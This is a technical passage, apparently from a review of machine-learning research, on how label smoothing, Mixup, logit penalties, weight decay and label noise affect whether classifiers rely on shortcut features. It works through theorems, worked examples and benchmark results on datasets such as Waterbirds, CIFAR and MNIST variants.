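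The chest X-rays did contain a shortcut. The researchers trained one set of networks to detect COVID-19 on a Spanish collection in which positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals. They trained a second set after adding a large collection of negative cases from a single hospital, so these networks could often classify an X-ray by recognising its source. They tested both sets on X-rays from elsewhere and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients.

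Adding the second collection made the training set more than ten times as large but lowered this score for both methods, from 0.812 to 0.747 for one and from 0.778 to 0.711 for the other. The paper is inconsistent about which method had the higher scores, so it's unclear from this experiment which was better overall. But both scores fell by nearly the same amount, and Pohjonen and colleagues conclude that the penalty did not stop the networks from learning to recognise the hospital. They recommend removing obvious shortcuts from the training data instead of relying on the penalty to overcome them.

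## Label smoothing and Mixup on data with a perfect shortcut

The added chest X-rays were all negative, so recognising their source never gave a wrong answer in training. This made the source a perfect shortcut, meaning one that no training example contradicts. Without exceptions to the shortcut, a network is under less pressure to learn another feature.

Chidambaram and Ge (2025) showed in *For Better or for Worse?* that, on data with a perfect shortcut, label smoothing and Mixup both favour the feature that varies least among examples of the same class. When that feature was the shortcut, classifiers trained with either method relied on it and did badly on the test data, while weight decay gave much better results. The logit penalty in *Gradient Starvation* also limits confidence, yet it seemed to make networks use the features they had neglected.

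### The theorems

The main theorems concern linear classifiers with two classes. The margin of an example is u = w·(yx), where x is the input, y is the label (+1 or −1) and w is the list of weights. Chidambaram and Ge divide the coordinates of x into a low-variance group L and a high-variance group H, with weights w_L and w_H, and treat each group as one feature.

Theorem 3.3 covers cross-entropy with weight decay. It assumes that H separates the classes better than L does: for every weight vector of length 1 that uses only L, there is one of length 1 that uses only H and gives a larger margin on every example. The weights that minimise the loss then satisfy

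‖w_H‖² ≥ ½‖w‖²

so at least half of the squared weight is on H. If L had more than half, shifting some of it to H could raise every margin without increasing the weight-decay penalty. The same conclusion holds for the max-margin solution.

Theorem 3.6 covers label smoothing at any α between 0 and 1. It makes two assumptions:

- The average of yx_L is not zero, so L carries some information about the label.
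- The variance of yx_H is greater than some constant ρ > 0 in every direction.

Every set of weights that minimises the smoothed loss then satisfies

‖w_H‖ < O(‖Σ_L‖)

where Σ_L is the covariance matrix of yx_L. As the spread of L shrinks to zero, the weight on H does too, even if H separates the classes perfectly. Theorem 3.7 gives the same result for Mixup with any symmetric distribution of the blending weight, apart from the trivial case in which Mixup never blends anything.

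The printed proof of Theorem 3.6 supports a slower rate than the theorem states. It bounds the square of ‖w_H‖ by a multiple of the variance of L, so the weight on H still shrinks to zero, at least as fast as the standard deviation of L.

The name "minimum variance" is also slightly misleading, because the variance matters only relative to the square of the feature's mean. Multiplying a feature by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves every margin unchanged, and the smoothed loss depends only on the margins. Weight decay does depend on a feature's scale, because a feature with small values needs a large weight.

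The results apply to the minimum of the expected loss over the whole data distribution, and they require bounded inputs. Chidambaram and Ge point out that Mixup and ordinary training can reach the same solution on some Gaussian data, which is unbounded.

### Why a finite target penalises uneven margins

With two classes, the smoothed loss on one example is

φ(u) = log(1 + exp(−u)) + (α/2)u

The hard-label loss is the same expression without the last term. That term is linear, so both losses have the same curvature, σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), at every margin. Convexity alone therefore cannot explain why smoothing favours even margins. Unlike the hard-label loss, the smoothed loss has its minimum at a finite margin.

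With α = 0.1, the target margin is 2.94. If every example has this margin, the smoothed loss is 0.199. If half the examples have a margin of 0.94 and the other half 4.94, the average margin is unchanged, but the smoothed loss rises to 0.315 and the hard-label loss rises from 0.051 to 0.168. Multiplying all the classifier's weights by five makes up for the uneven margins under hard labels, cutting the loss to 0.004, but it raises the smoothed loss to 0.74.

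The proof of Theorem 3.6 makes this precise. The smoothed loss goes to infinity as the weights grow, so it is enough to consider weights below some maximum size. The inputs are bounded too, and the curvature therefore stays above some positive constant c. Such a function is called strongly convex, and its average satisfies

E[φ(u)] ≥ φ(E[u]) + (c/2)Var(u)

A classifier that uses only L can make its average margin equal the target, and the variance of its margins goes to zero as the spread of L shrinks. Weight on H adds variance that does not go to zero, so a classifier with a fixed amount of weight on H has a higher loss once the spread of L is small enough.

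Mixup needs a longer proof because each blend has its own target, and no single set of model weights can match them all. Chidambaram and Ge fix the blending weight, show that the loss is strongly convex for that value, and then prove that a suitable solution using only L exists.

### The weaker result for nonlinear networks

For any model g that turns an input into class probabilities, Chidambaram and Ge derive a lower bound on the smoothed loss:

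loss(g) ≥ minimum + C Σ_y π_y Var(g(X) | Y = y)

Here π_y is the frequency of class y and C is a positive constant. (The paper's printed formula takes the variance of a conditional mean, which is always zero, but the proof supports the version above.) The bound means that a model whose outputs vary a lot within a class cannot be close to the minimum. A similar bound holds for Mixup, with the variance taken over blends of the same two classes at the same blending weight.

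This bound applies only to the network's outputs and does not determine which features produce them. A nonlinear network can produce outputs of constant size from a feature whose size varies between examples. For instance, if a feature times the label is either 0.5 or 1.5, two hidden units can clip the feature to the range from −0.5 to 0.5, so that the clipped feature times the label is always 0.5. The network could then minimise the smoothed loss without using the shortcut. Whether training finds that solution depends on the optimiser and the starting weights, which the bound does not cover.

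The bound also does not distinguish label smoothing from ordinary training without weight decay. If p is the predicted probability of the correct class, the hard-label loss −log p is at least 1 − p, which is at least (1 − p)². The variance of p and the summed variances of the wrong classes' probabilities are each at most the average of (1 − p)². The average hard-label loss is therefore at least half the total within-class variance, which is the same kind of inequality with C = ½. Weight decay changes this, because producing identical outputs within each class may require weights so large that the penalty outweighs the reduction in loss.

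Chidambaram and Ge also measured variance in real networks, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without an added shortcut. They trained ResNet-18 with weight decay alone and then added either label smoothing at α = 0.1 or Mixup with a uniform blending weight. The table shows the activation variance within each class, summed over the units of the last hidden layer and averaged over the classes.

| Dataset | Training | Test error | Activation variance |
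|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Weight decay | 8.4% | 198 |
| CIFAR-10 | With label smoothing | 8.0% | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | With Mixup | 5.9% | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | Weight decay | 31.6% | 673 |
| CIFAR-100 | With label smoothing | 28.6% | 55 |
| CIFAR-100 | With Mixup | 26.8% | 82 |

Lower variance accompanied lower error in most of the comparisons, but Chidambaram and Ge do not claim that it caused the improvement. The variance also depends on the scale of the activations. Halving every activation and doubling the weights of the last layer would cut the variance to a quarter without changing the features or the predictions. Label smoothing limits the size of the logits, so some of the drop in variance may reflect smaller activations.

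The pattern did not hold for the much deeper ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10. Average activation variance was 491 with weight decay, 2,280 with label smoothing and 1,701 with Mixup, and it varied widely between runs. The variance of the output probabilities still fell, from 0.110 with weight decay to 0.088 with label smoothing and 0.054 with Mixup. These results are consistent with the nonlinear bound, which constrains the outputs but not the hidden layers.

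### One altered value in each picture

To test the effect of a perfect shortcut, Chidambaram and Ge took two classes from CIFAR-10 and two from CIFAR-100. They standardised the images, then replaced the first number in each training image with 0.1 times its label, giving +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. This number was the same for every training image in a class, so it identified the label perfectly. They left the test images unchanged.

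They then trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, with 20 evenly spaced settings of each method:

- weight decay from 0 to 0.1
- label smoothing with α from 0 to 0.75
- Mixup with the parameter a of its Beta(a, a) distribution from 0 to 8

Test error was high at every setting of label smoothing and Mixup, but much lower with weight decay at every strength above zero. The results were similar when the altered value was as small as 0.00001. The researchers also compared the weight on the altered value with the weights on the rest of the picture, and concluded that the classifiers trained with label smoothing or Mixup had learned to use only the altered value.

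The smoothing levels covered a wide enough range that an unlucky choice of α can't explain the results. The smallest nonzero α, about 0.04, gives a target confidence of 0.98, and the largest gives 0.625. Adding a weight decay of 0.0005 to smoothing or Mixup made little difference.

However, training on hard labels without weight decay also gave a high test error. The experiment therefore shows that label smoothing and Mixup did not fix a failure that weight decay fixed. It does not show that limiting confidence made the classifier worse than plain training.

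In theory, long training with hard labels should approach the max-margin solution, which Chidambaram and Ge expect to use the rest of the picture. They suggest that their networks did not reach it partly because training was too short and partly because they used a version of Adam as the optimiser. Adam divides each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients. A weight on a very small input can therefore grow about as fast as the others if its gradient keeps the same sign, which removes most of the disadvantage of the input's small size.

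A classifier can also have a high test error even if it has learned a good deal from the unaltered part of the picture. After standardisation, an unaltered value typically differs from zero by around 1, ten times as much as the altered value. Suppose a classifier gets a margin of 1.5 from the altered first value and another 1.5 from the rest of the picture. In a test picture, where the first value is unaltered, that value can contribute around 15 in either direction and outweigh the rest. The comparison of the weights is better evidence that the classifier had not learned much from the rest of the picture.

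Chidambaram and Ge ran a cleaner test on synthetic data with ten coordinates. Five were always 0.1 times the label, and the other five ranged from 1 to 100 times the label. With label smoothing or Mixup, the weights on the five variable coordinates quickly fell to almost zero as the labels became softer. With weight decay, those weights stayed well above zero, even when the decay was strong. Adding a little noise to the constant coordinates did not change the outcome.

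### Faint backgrounds behind handwritten digits

Chidambaram and Ge ran a second experiment with a nonlinear network and all ten MNIST digits. They gave each digit class its own background colour in the training data and reassigned the colours among the classes in the test data. The network had one hidden layer of 2,048 units and trained for 20 epochs, with the same settings for weight decay, label smoothing and Mixup as before. As in the first experiment, test error was high at every level of smoothing and Mixup, and much lower at every weight decay above zero.

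The background colours were very faint, with no red, green or blue value above 16 on a scale that normally runs to 255. The brightest parts of a digit could be about 16 times as intense as its background. Chidambaram and Ge explain that weight decay needed this difference to succeed, whereas smoothing and Mixup would fail even without it. With vivid backgrounds, weight decay would probably have failed too.

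MNIST digits are centred, so if each class has a fixed background colour, the corners of a picture almost always show it. Pixels nearer the centre vary more within a class, because the digit covers different ones in different pictures. A network can therefore use the colour in the corners, which hardly varies within a class, whereas the shape of a handwritten 4 differs from one writer to the next.

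These small experiments used logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer, the shortcuts were artificial, and each result averages five training runs. The failure still appeared across the whole range of strengths, including in the hidden-layer network, which could in principle have turned varied digit shapes into even outputs.

### A worked example with two features

The methods can reach opposite solutions on the same data, as in the following example. A linear classifier gives weight v to a shortcut feature and weight w to a core feature. The shortcut times the label is 0.09 or 0.11, and the core feature times the label is 0.5 or 1.5, with all four combinations equally likely. Either feature alone can classify every training example correctly.

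Near its minimum, the smoothed loss is close to a squared error around the target margin u*. Minimising the average of (margin − u*)² gives each independent feature a weight proportional to its mean divided by its variance:

- shortcut: 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000
- core feature: 1/0.25 = 4

The common factor is u*/(1 + 100 + 4), where 100 and 4 are the two features' squared means divided by their variances. With α = 0.1, the target margin u* is 2.94, so v = 28.0 and w = 0.11. Minimising the exact smoothed loss gives weights of about 28.4 and 0.11, so the approximation is good here.

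The max-margin solution depends only on the most difficult example, whose features have values of 0.09 and 0.5. The smallest weights that give this example a margin of 1 are proportional to those values, so v = 0.35 and w = 1.94. The core feature gets most of the weight only because its values are larger.

The next table adds weight decay and the logit penalty. The weight-decay row is for the model that minimises the average hard-label loss plus the weight-decay penalty with μ = 0.1. The logit-penalty row uses λ = 0.01 and the same squared-error approximation as label smoothing.

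| Method | Shortcut weight v | Core weight w | Margins in training | Margins with the shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 28.0 | 0.11 | 2.58 to 3.25 | −3.03 to −2.36 |
| Logit penalty | 32.0 | 0.13 | 2.94 to 3.71 | −3.46 to −2.69 |
| Weight decay | 0.21 | 1.50 | 0.77 to 2.27 | 0.73 to 2.23 |
| Maximum margin | 0.35 | 1.94 | 1.00 to 2.94 | 0.93 to 2.87 |

When the shortcut reverses, models trained with label smoothing or the logit penalty misclassify every example, while the max-margin solution and models trained with weight decay classify them all correctly.

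Low confidence does not cause this failure. The classifier with weight decay is the least confident of the four in training (68 per cent on the hardest examples and 91 per cent on the easiest), yet it relies on the core feature. Weight decay penalizes large weights but lets margins differ between examples. Label smoothing pushes every example toward the same margin and does not penalize the large weight that this requires.

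Most engineers combine label smoothing with weight decay, and the combination could favour either the shortcut or the core feature. In this example, a weight-decay term of 0.0005 adds about 0.2 to the loss of the shortcut solution. A solution that uses only the core feature has a smoothed loss just 0.06 above the minimum, so the combined loss would no longer favour the shortcut solution over it. The altered-value experiment shows that such a small amount of weight decay is not always enough to remove the preference for the shortcut.

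### The logit penalty on a perfect shortcut

The table's result for the logit penalty is a prediction from the same theory, not an experiment by Chidambaram and Ge. Like the smoothed loss, the penalised loss has a finite minimum. Its curvature is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) + λ, which never falls below λ, so the loss is strongly convex at every margin, even if the weights are unbounded. The proof of Theorem 3.6 therefore applies with few changes. In a linear model with a perfect and almost constant shortcut, a logit penalty without weight decay should fail for the same reason as label smoothing.

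This conflicts with the hopes for the method expressed in *Gradient Starvation*, which borrows a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can reach zero training loss either by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that learning the arrows is harmless as long as the network also learns chess, and that the book already contains the information needed to learn it. But the arrows are a perfect shortcut with no variation. If the target margin is finite, then once the arrows bring every position to it, learning chess can't lower the loss further, and any uneven contribution from chess knowledge would raise it.

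Pezeshki and colleagues nearly raise this objection when they discuss squared-error loss, which also sets a fixed target for each example. They note that this target is hard to choose when some cats have more cat-like features than others. Their own penalty has the same problem because it sets the same best margin for every example.

The theory behind the logit penalty does not rule out this outcome. It shows that the penalty stops a feature's strength from affecting the response to the other features. But in the chess book and the worked example, the shortcut has the smaller values, and its advantage comes from being more uniform rather than from strength.

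The chest X-ray results of Pohjonen and colleagues fit the prediction but support it only weakly, because the scores fell about as much with weight decay. This may be because differences between scanners and hospitals affect the whole image and are not faint.

### Reconciling the opposite results

In the linear example from Puli and colleagues, the logit penalty favoured the core feature and long training with hard labels favoured the shortcut. This result and the worked example follow the same rule, though they look like opposites. A finite target favours the feature that gives the most even margins. In Puli's data, the core feature never varied within a class, while the exceptions gave the shortcut a within-class variance of 36, compared with a squared mean of 64.

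The size of the shortcut determines what happens without a finite target. It was ten times as large as the core feature in Puli's example and much smaller in the experiments of Chidambaram and Ge. For linear classifiers, the two properties together suggest four cases:

| Shortcut in training | Smaller values than the core feature | Larger values than the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| No exceptions and nearly constant | Finite target fails, weight decay succeeds | Both fail |
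| Exceptions that the classifier can memorise | Both can succeed | Finite target can succeed, maximum margin fails |

The published disagreement about whether limiting confidence improves robustness comes from the top-left and bottom-right cells. Researchers who tested only one of these cells would reach the opposite conclusion from those who tested only the other.

A few exceptions to the shortcut may not be enough to change the outcome. Suppose that, in the worked example, the product of the shortcut and the label is 0.1 for most examples and −0.1 for a small share of exceptions. With 10 per cent exceptions, at the exact minimum of the smoothed loss for α = 0.1, the shortcut contributes about 0.7 and the core feature 1.2 or 3.6, so the classifier is still right when the shortcut reverses. With 1 per cent exceptions, the shortcut contributes about 1.9 and the core feature only 0.5 or 1.5,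 so the classifier is wrong on every example when the shortcut reverses. The max-margin solution ignores the shortcut in both cases, because giving it any weight would reduce the margin on the hardest exceptions.

A reliable feature can still produce uneven margins. In the two-crescent problem, the horizontal coordinate separated the classes perfectly, but some points lay right next to the gap and others far from it. A rule based on that coordinate gives very uneven margins unless it is extremely steep. A logit penalty can therefore favour the curved boundary over this rule.

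Using more features can make the margins more even. Chidambaram and Ge describe an earlier theoretical study of Mixup that they did with other colleagues. In it, each class has two features, with strengths b and C − b. The value of b varies between examples, so the strength of each feature varies too, but their sum is always C. A network that weights the two features equally therefore has constant margins. Here, a form of Mixup that always blends pairs of examples in equal parts provably learns both features, while ordinary training learns only one for almost every class. A finite target can thus encourage a network to use several features whose variations cancel out, or only one feature that is already constant.

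The experiments differ in other ways that could have affected the results:

| Experiment | Method | Exceptions to the shortcut | Added label noise | Choice of settings | Did the method help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class CIFAR, altered value | Label smoothing, Mixup | None | None | Full range reported | No |
| Ten-class MNIST, faint backgrounds | Label smoothing, Mixup | None | None | Full range reported | No |
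| Two-class Colored MNIST | Logit penalty | 15% of examples | 25% of labels | Tuned on the test set | Yes, with a delayed start |
| CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments | Logit penalty | A minority of examples | None | Tuned on validation data | Yes |

Label noise probably does not explain the success on Colored MNIST. It makes digit shape a less even feature than colour, so the minimum-variance rule favours colour, as the log-odds calculation did.

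The two MNIST experiments also used the same type of network, a small fully connected one. Network type may matter more for CelebA and Waterbirds, where a deep network can use its many layers to turn an uneven core feature into an even one, while a linear classifier can only change the weights on fixed features.

Tuning could explain part of the difference. Chidambaram and Ge tried many strengths of label smoothing and Mixup, but applied both methods from the start of training. The logit penalty failed on Colored MNIST when Zhang and colleagues used it from the start. Starting later might have helped label smoothing too, although a perfect shortcut leaves no misclassified examples from which the network could later learn another feature.

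The difference between the methods is probably less important. Above the target margin, a logit penalty pulls the margin back much harder than label smoothing does, so it should tolerate uneven margins even less. This would make the logit penalty more likely to fail on data with a perfect shortcut.

### Larger benchmarks

The standard benchmarks contain exceptions to their shortcuts. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water in the Waterbirds training data. These 240 pictures are few, but they are evidence against the shortcut, and the perfect-shortcut experiments removed evidence of this kind.

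*Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) measured how much exceptions to the shortcut matter in ordinary training. The researchers made six versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the type of bird in 70 to 100 per cent of the training pictures.

| Agreement between background and bird | Worst-group accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.4% | 93.1% |
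| 80% | 83.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 76.4% | 88.1% |
| 95% | 71.3% | 85.6% |
| 99% | 48.7% | 75.7% |
| 100% | 30.3% | 66.8% |

Worst-group accuracy fell by 13 points as agreement between the shortcut and the label rose from 70 to 95 per cent, and by another 41 points as it rose from 95 to 100 per cent. Results from data with some exceptions to the shortcut are therefore a poor guide to results from data with none, even for a network without an explicit limit on its confidence.

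The comparison did not include label smoothing or a logit penalty, but trying both on the same six datasets would be a good test of the minimum-variance explanation. If that explanation applies to deep networks, the 10-point gain that Puli and colleagues found for the logit penalty on Waterbirds should shrink as the last exceptions to the shortcut disappear, and might turn into a loss. The test would also need to vary how visible the background is, because weight decay succeeded on MNIST only with faint colours.

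The choice of validation data also matters. *Out of Spuriousity* notes that each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water in the Waterbirds validation and test sets. Anyone who tunes on that validation set is therefore using data without the shortcut, even if they ignore the background labels. Puli and colleagues still found a gain of almost 10 points on Waterbirds when they tuned by class alone, but if they used the standard validation set, that result is less independent of the shortcut than it appears. A test with a perfect shortcut would need either a validation set that also contains the shortcut or a method whose strength is fixed in advance.

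## Noisy labels and the cost of learning a complex feature

A wrong label contradicts a shortcut just as a true exception does. In Waterbirds, the 240 true exceptions make up 5 per cent of the training pictures. Flipping 5 per cent of the labels at random would create about 228 false exceptions, which carry no information about the birds. Whether such noise acts like label smoothing depends on how often the labels change.

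### Fresh noise and fixed noise

Suppose a training program redraws the labels at every step, replacing each one with probability α by a class chosen uniformly at random. The average of these labels is the smoothed label, as *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) points out. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the expected loss and gradient are the same as those from training on the smoothed label.

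With two classes, redrawing labels at rate α flips each one with probability p = α/2. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) shows that the expected loss under these flips is lowest at a margin of log((1 − p)/p), which is also the target margin of label smoothing.

Individual training steps still differ between smoothed and redrawn labels. At the target margin, the smoothed loss has no gradient. With labels redrawn at rate α = 0.1, 95 per cent of steps push the margin up with a gradient of magnitude 0.05, and 5 per cent push it down with a gradient of magnitude 0.95. These gradients average to zero, but their standard deviation is 0.22. Damian and colleagues show that this randomness acts like an extra penalty on sharp minima, where a small change in the parameters raises the loss steeply.

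*DisturbLabel* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016) proposed redrawing labels at random to reduce overfitting, and compared this with using soft labels that had the same average. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, redrawn labels clearly improved the accuracy of a small convolutional network, while soft labels left it almost unchanged.

If the program instead flips some labels once, before training, each example keeps one hard label throughout. A network that treats similar examples alike cannot fit the wrong labels, so its average loss over a large dataset is still close to the smoothed loss. But a network with enough capacity can memorise every label with confidence close to 1. Training is then no longer equivalent to label smoothing, and nothing limits the network's confidence.

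Label noise makes memorisation harder when it changes at every training step. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025), each input consists of a patch with a weak signal and a patch of random noise. Ordinary gradient descent fits the labels by memorising the noise patches, and its test error stays at 24 per cent or more. Flipping a new, small share of the labels at each step brings the error close to zero when the inputs have enough dimensions. Each flip partly undoes what the network has memorised about that example, but the signal appears in every example, so the effects of the flips on it average out. A shortcut also appears in many examples, so changing the label noise at each step should not suppress it in this way.

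### How fixed noise can favour a shortcut

In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) analyse a linear classifier with many more input dimensions than training examples. The classifier can memorise any example that its main feature gets wrong, and each memorised example increases the size of its weights by a roughly constant amount. The shortcut agrees with the true label in a fraction γ of the n examples, and fixed noise flips a fraction η of the labels.

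- A classifier that uses the core feature has to memorise ηn examples.
- A classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorise [(1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη]n examples.

A network that uses the core feature therefore memorises n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) fewer examples than one that uses the shortcut. With n = 1,000 and γ = 0.95, the difference is 50 examples when the labels are clean, 40 with 10 per cent noise and 25 with 25 per cent noise. The theorem assumes that the core feature needs larger weights than the shortcut. If noise makes the difference too small to offset those larger weights, the shortcut solution has the smaller weights overall, and gradient descent tends towards it. More data has the opposite effect, because the difference grows with n.

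Qiao and Low found that on real pictures, flipping 10 per cent of the training labels cut worst-group accuracy from 86.7 to 61.4 per cent on Waterbirds and from 88.1 to 63.1 per cent on CelebA. These falls reflect the general damage that wrong labels do as well as any greater reliance on the shortcut. The networks also memorised relatively little of the noise on Waterbirds, so the theorem may explain only part of the fall there.

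### Training on wrong labels first

Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features*, report a benefit from fixed noise. They flipped 10 per cent of the labels, trained a network until it fitted the altered labels well, and then continued training with the original labels. They compared this network with one trained only on the original labels.

In their artificial "slab" data, a feature's complexity is defined as the number of pieces in the rule it requires. A single cut-off separates the classes along the simplest coordinate. Along the others, the classes alternate in bands, so a rule needs several cut-offs. For pictures, the researchers relied on judgement. Each picture in the Dominoes data shows a handwritten 0 or 1 above an item of clothing, and they treated the digit as the simple feature.

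Reliance on a feature was measured by shuffling its values among the test examples and leaving everything else unchanged. Accuracy falls to about 50 per cent if the network uses only that feature, and does not change if the network ignores it.

| Training data | Feature shuffled | Accuracy after standard training | Accuracy after noisy pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slabs | Simplest | 50.3% | 64.2% |
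| Slabs | Second | 100% | 91.6% |
| Slabs | Third | 100% | 97.1% |
| Dominoes, digit always right | Digit | 52.5% | 53.6% |
| Dominoes, digit always right | Clothing | 98.3% | 88.6% |
| Dominoes, digit right 95% of the time | Digit | 93.1% | 81.2% |
| Dominoes, digit right 95% of the time | Clothing | 56.5% | 57.2% |

The slab results support the claim that noisy pre-training spreads reliance over more features. The Dominoes results are less clear. When the digit always matched the label, noisy pre-training made the network use the clothing more, but the network depended on the digit almost as much as before. When the digit matched the label only 95 per cent of the time, the network already relied more on the clothing after standard training, and noisy pre-training increased its reliance on the digit, the simpler and less reliable feature. When CIFAR-10 vehicles replaced the clothing and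 the digit still matched 95 per cent of the time, noisy pre-training reduced reliance on the vehicles.

On Waterbirds with a perfect background shortcut, accuracy on birds in unusual surroundings rose from 38.5 to 44.1 per cent, but accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings fell from 85.2 to 78.1 per cent. The two test groups are equally large, so overall accuracy fell slightly, from 61.9 to 61.1 per cent. Always answering "landbird" would have scored 78 per cent in both groups, so a drift towards that answer would also raise the first figure and lower the second. The result is therefore weak evidence that these small, fully connected networks learned more about birds.

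### Lower confidence or memorisation

Memorisation explains the effect of noisy pre-training better than lower confidence does. In the first phase, the network fits fixed labels instead of settling at a lower confidence. The second phase uses clean hard labels, so the target confidence is 1. Vashisht and colleagues suggest that fitting the wrong labels produces a complicated decision boundary, and that later training gets stuck near it.

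In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with entirely random labels, then with the correct ones. The network fitted the correct labels perfectly but reached only 56.0 per cent test accuracy, compared with 84.8 per cent from an ordinary start. Its parameters moved only a short distance in the second phase. A complicated boundary is therefore not necessarily useful. Data augmentation together with weight decay removed almost all of the accuracy gap, so noisy pre-training may have little effect in normal training.

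Lower confidence does not seem to be the cause, because fresh noise should then have a similar effect, and in one experiment it did not. Damian and colleagues started from a memorised solution of this kind, with 48 per cent test accuracy, and trained the network with labels flipped afresh at a rate of 20 per cent. The network left that solution, and its test accuracy came within 1 percentage point of an ordinarily trained network's.

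Vashisht and colleagues also tested label smoothing, which they describe as equivalent to label noise. On the slab data with α = 0.2, accuracy was 75.0 per cent after shuffling the simplest coordinate, a larger change than noisy pre-training produced. On Waterbirds with the perfect shortcut, smoothing raised accuracy in unusual surroundings to 43.5 per cent, and combining it with noisy pre-training raised accuracy to 51.1 per cent. The gains roughly add up, which suggests that the two methods work through separate mechanisms.

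The preference for low-variance features could explain the effect of label smoothing. As in the two-crescent problem, a rule that uses only the simplest coordinate gives uneven margins, and adding the other coordinates can make them more even.

### Feature choice as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a more general account of when a network adopts a complex feature. Imagine sending someone the labels of N pictures that they already have. One can first describe a classifier, then send only the information needed to correct its predictions. The expected length of the message in bits is

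L + N × ℓ

where L is the cost of describing the classifier and ℓ is its average cross-entropy loss, with logarithms to base 2. A complex feature c gives a shorter message than a simple feature s when

N(ℓₛ − ℓ_c) > L_c − Lₛ

The left side grows with the number of examples, while the right side is fixed. So simplicity bias should weaken as the dataset grows, as long as the complex feature predicts the labels better.

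To estimate L for one feature, Marty and colleagues shuffled all the other features, trained networks on increasing amounts of data and measured each network's loss on the next block of examples. L is the total loss above the final level, so it is low for a feature that a network can learn from few examples.

Their benchmark is a variant of Colored MNIST with digits from EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST. The meaning of the colours is reversed in one of two environments. A pattern of 32 black or white pixels at the edge can act as a watermark that reveals the environment. Each environment has its own set of patterns, so using the watermark requires memorising them. The two main experiments put the digit's shape on opposite sides of the trade-off:

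- In scenario A, colour predicts 75 per cent of the labels and shape predicts all of them. Shape costs more to learn but saves 0.81 bits per example.
- In scenario B, shape predicts 85 per cent of the labels. Colour alone is useless, but colour and watermark together predict every label. With 50 patterns per environment, this combination costs more than shape and saves 0.61 bits per example.

The savings follow from the stated accuracies if the network learns each feature perfectly. In scenario A, more data improves robustness because the network switches from colour to shape. In scenario B, more data eventually harms robustness because the network switches from shape to a combination that fails in new environments. When a dataset contains both kinds of alternative to shape, shape can dominate only between a minimum and a maximum number of examples.

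Marty and colleagues trained small networks on datasets of many sizes and recorded the size at which the main feature changed. Across different levels of noise and numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch between features, but the networks changed gradually. The agreement is also less surprising because the feature costs used in the predictions come from the learning curves of the same kind of network. The experiment mainly shows that how fast a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it uses when both are present.

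### The break-even point with noisy or smoothed labels

Marty and colleagues do not discuss label smoothing, so the extension below is not theirs. Suppose that a simple feature agrees with the true label in 90 per cent of examples, a complex feature always agrees, and describing the complex one takes 1,000 bits more. If a feature is wrong with probability e, the lowest possible loss is

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

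With clean labels, this gives 0.469 bits per example for the simple feature and 0 for the complex one, so the complex feature saves enough to offset its 1,000 bits after 1,000/0.469 ≈ 2,130 examples. Flipping labels with probability p changes the error rate from e to e + p(1 − 2e).

| Smoothing level α | Flip probability p | Loss, simple feature | Loss, complex feature | Saving per example | Break-even number of examples |
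|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 | 2,130 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.584 | 0.286 | 0.298 | 3,360 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.211 | 4,740 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.881 | 0.811 | 0.070 | 14,280 |

Label noise raises the loss more for the complex, more accurate feature than for the simple one, so learning the complex feature reduces the loss by less. Label smoothing with α matched to the noise rate gives the same expected losses. If smoothing doesn't change how hard each feature is to learn, a network trained with α = 0.1 should need about 1.6 times as much data before it learns the complex feature.

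For the EMNIST benchmark, the same calculation predicts that smoothing at α = 0.1 would increase the number of examples required by 44 per cent for the change from colour to shape in scenario A, and by 51 per cent for the change from shape to watermark in scenario B. Smoothing would thus harm robustness near the first change and protect it near the second. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction.

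One weakness of the analogy is that smoothed labels contain no mistakes. At p = 0.05, the simple feature contradicts 14 per cent of the noisy labels, and about a third of those contradictions come from flips. Under label smoothing, every contradiction is a true exception and points towards the complex feature. A network may then need fewer examples to learn that feature than it would with noisy labels, which would lower its cost and bring the break-even point forward.

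The smoothed loss is also not the length of any real message. Someone sending the original hard labels would still save 0.469 bits per example by using the complex feature, whatever loss the network minimised in training. If the noise is fixed and the network memorises it, the losses in the table no longer apply, because they were calculated for a network that cannot distinguish wrong labels from right ones.

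The break-even calculation also doesn't explain the slab results. Every coordinate in the slab data predicts the label perfectly, so using a more complex one doesn't lower the loss at any smoothing level, and networks should always use the simplest. Yet label smoothing made the networks use the others. The calculation uses the lowest loss each feature could achieve, so it leaves out the uneven margins that a network has to overcome to reach that loss.

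## Softmax temperature and the rank of hidden representations

The break-even calculation compares the losses a network could reach but ignores the path training takes, which softmax temperature changes. Raising the temperature lowers the network's confidence at the start of training, while the target confidence under hard labels remains 1.

With 100 classes, a correct logit that is 5 higher than all the others gives a confidence of 60 per cent at T = 1 but only 1.05 per cent at T = 100, where guessing would give 1 per cent. At T = 100, training with label smoothing of α = 0.1 would stop widening the gap between the correct logit and the others at 680, while training with hard labels would keep widening it.

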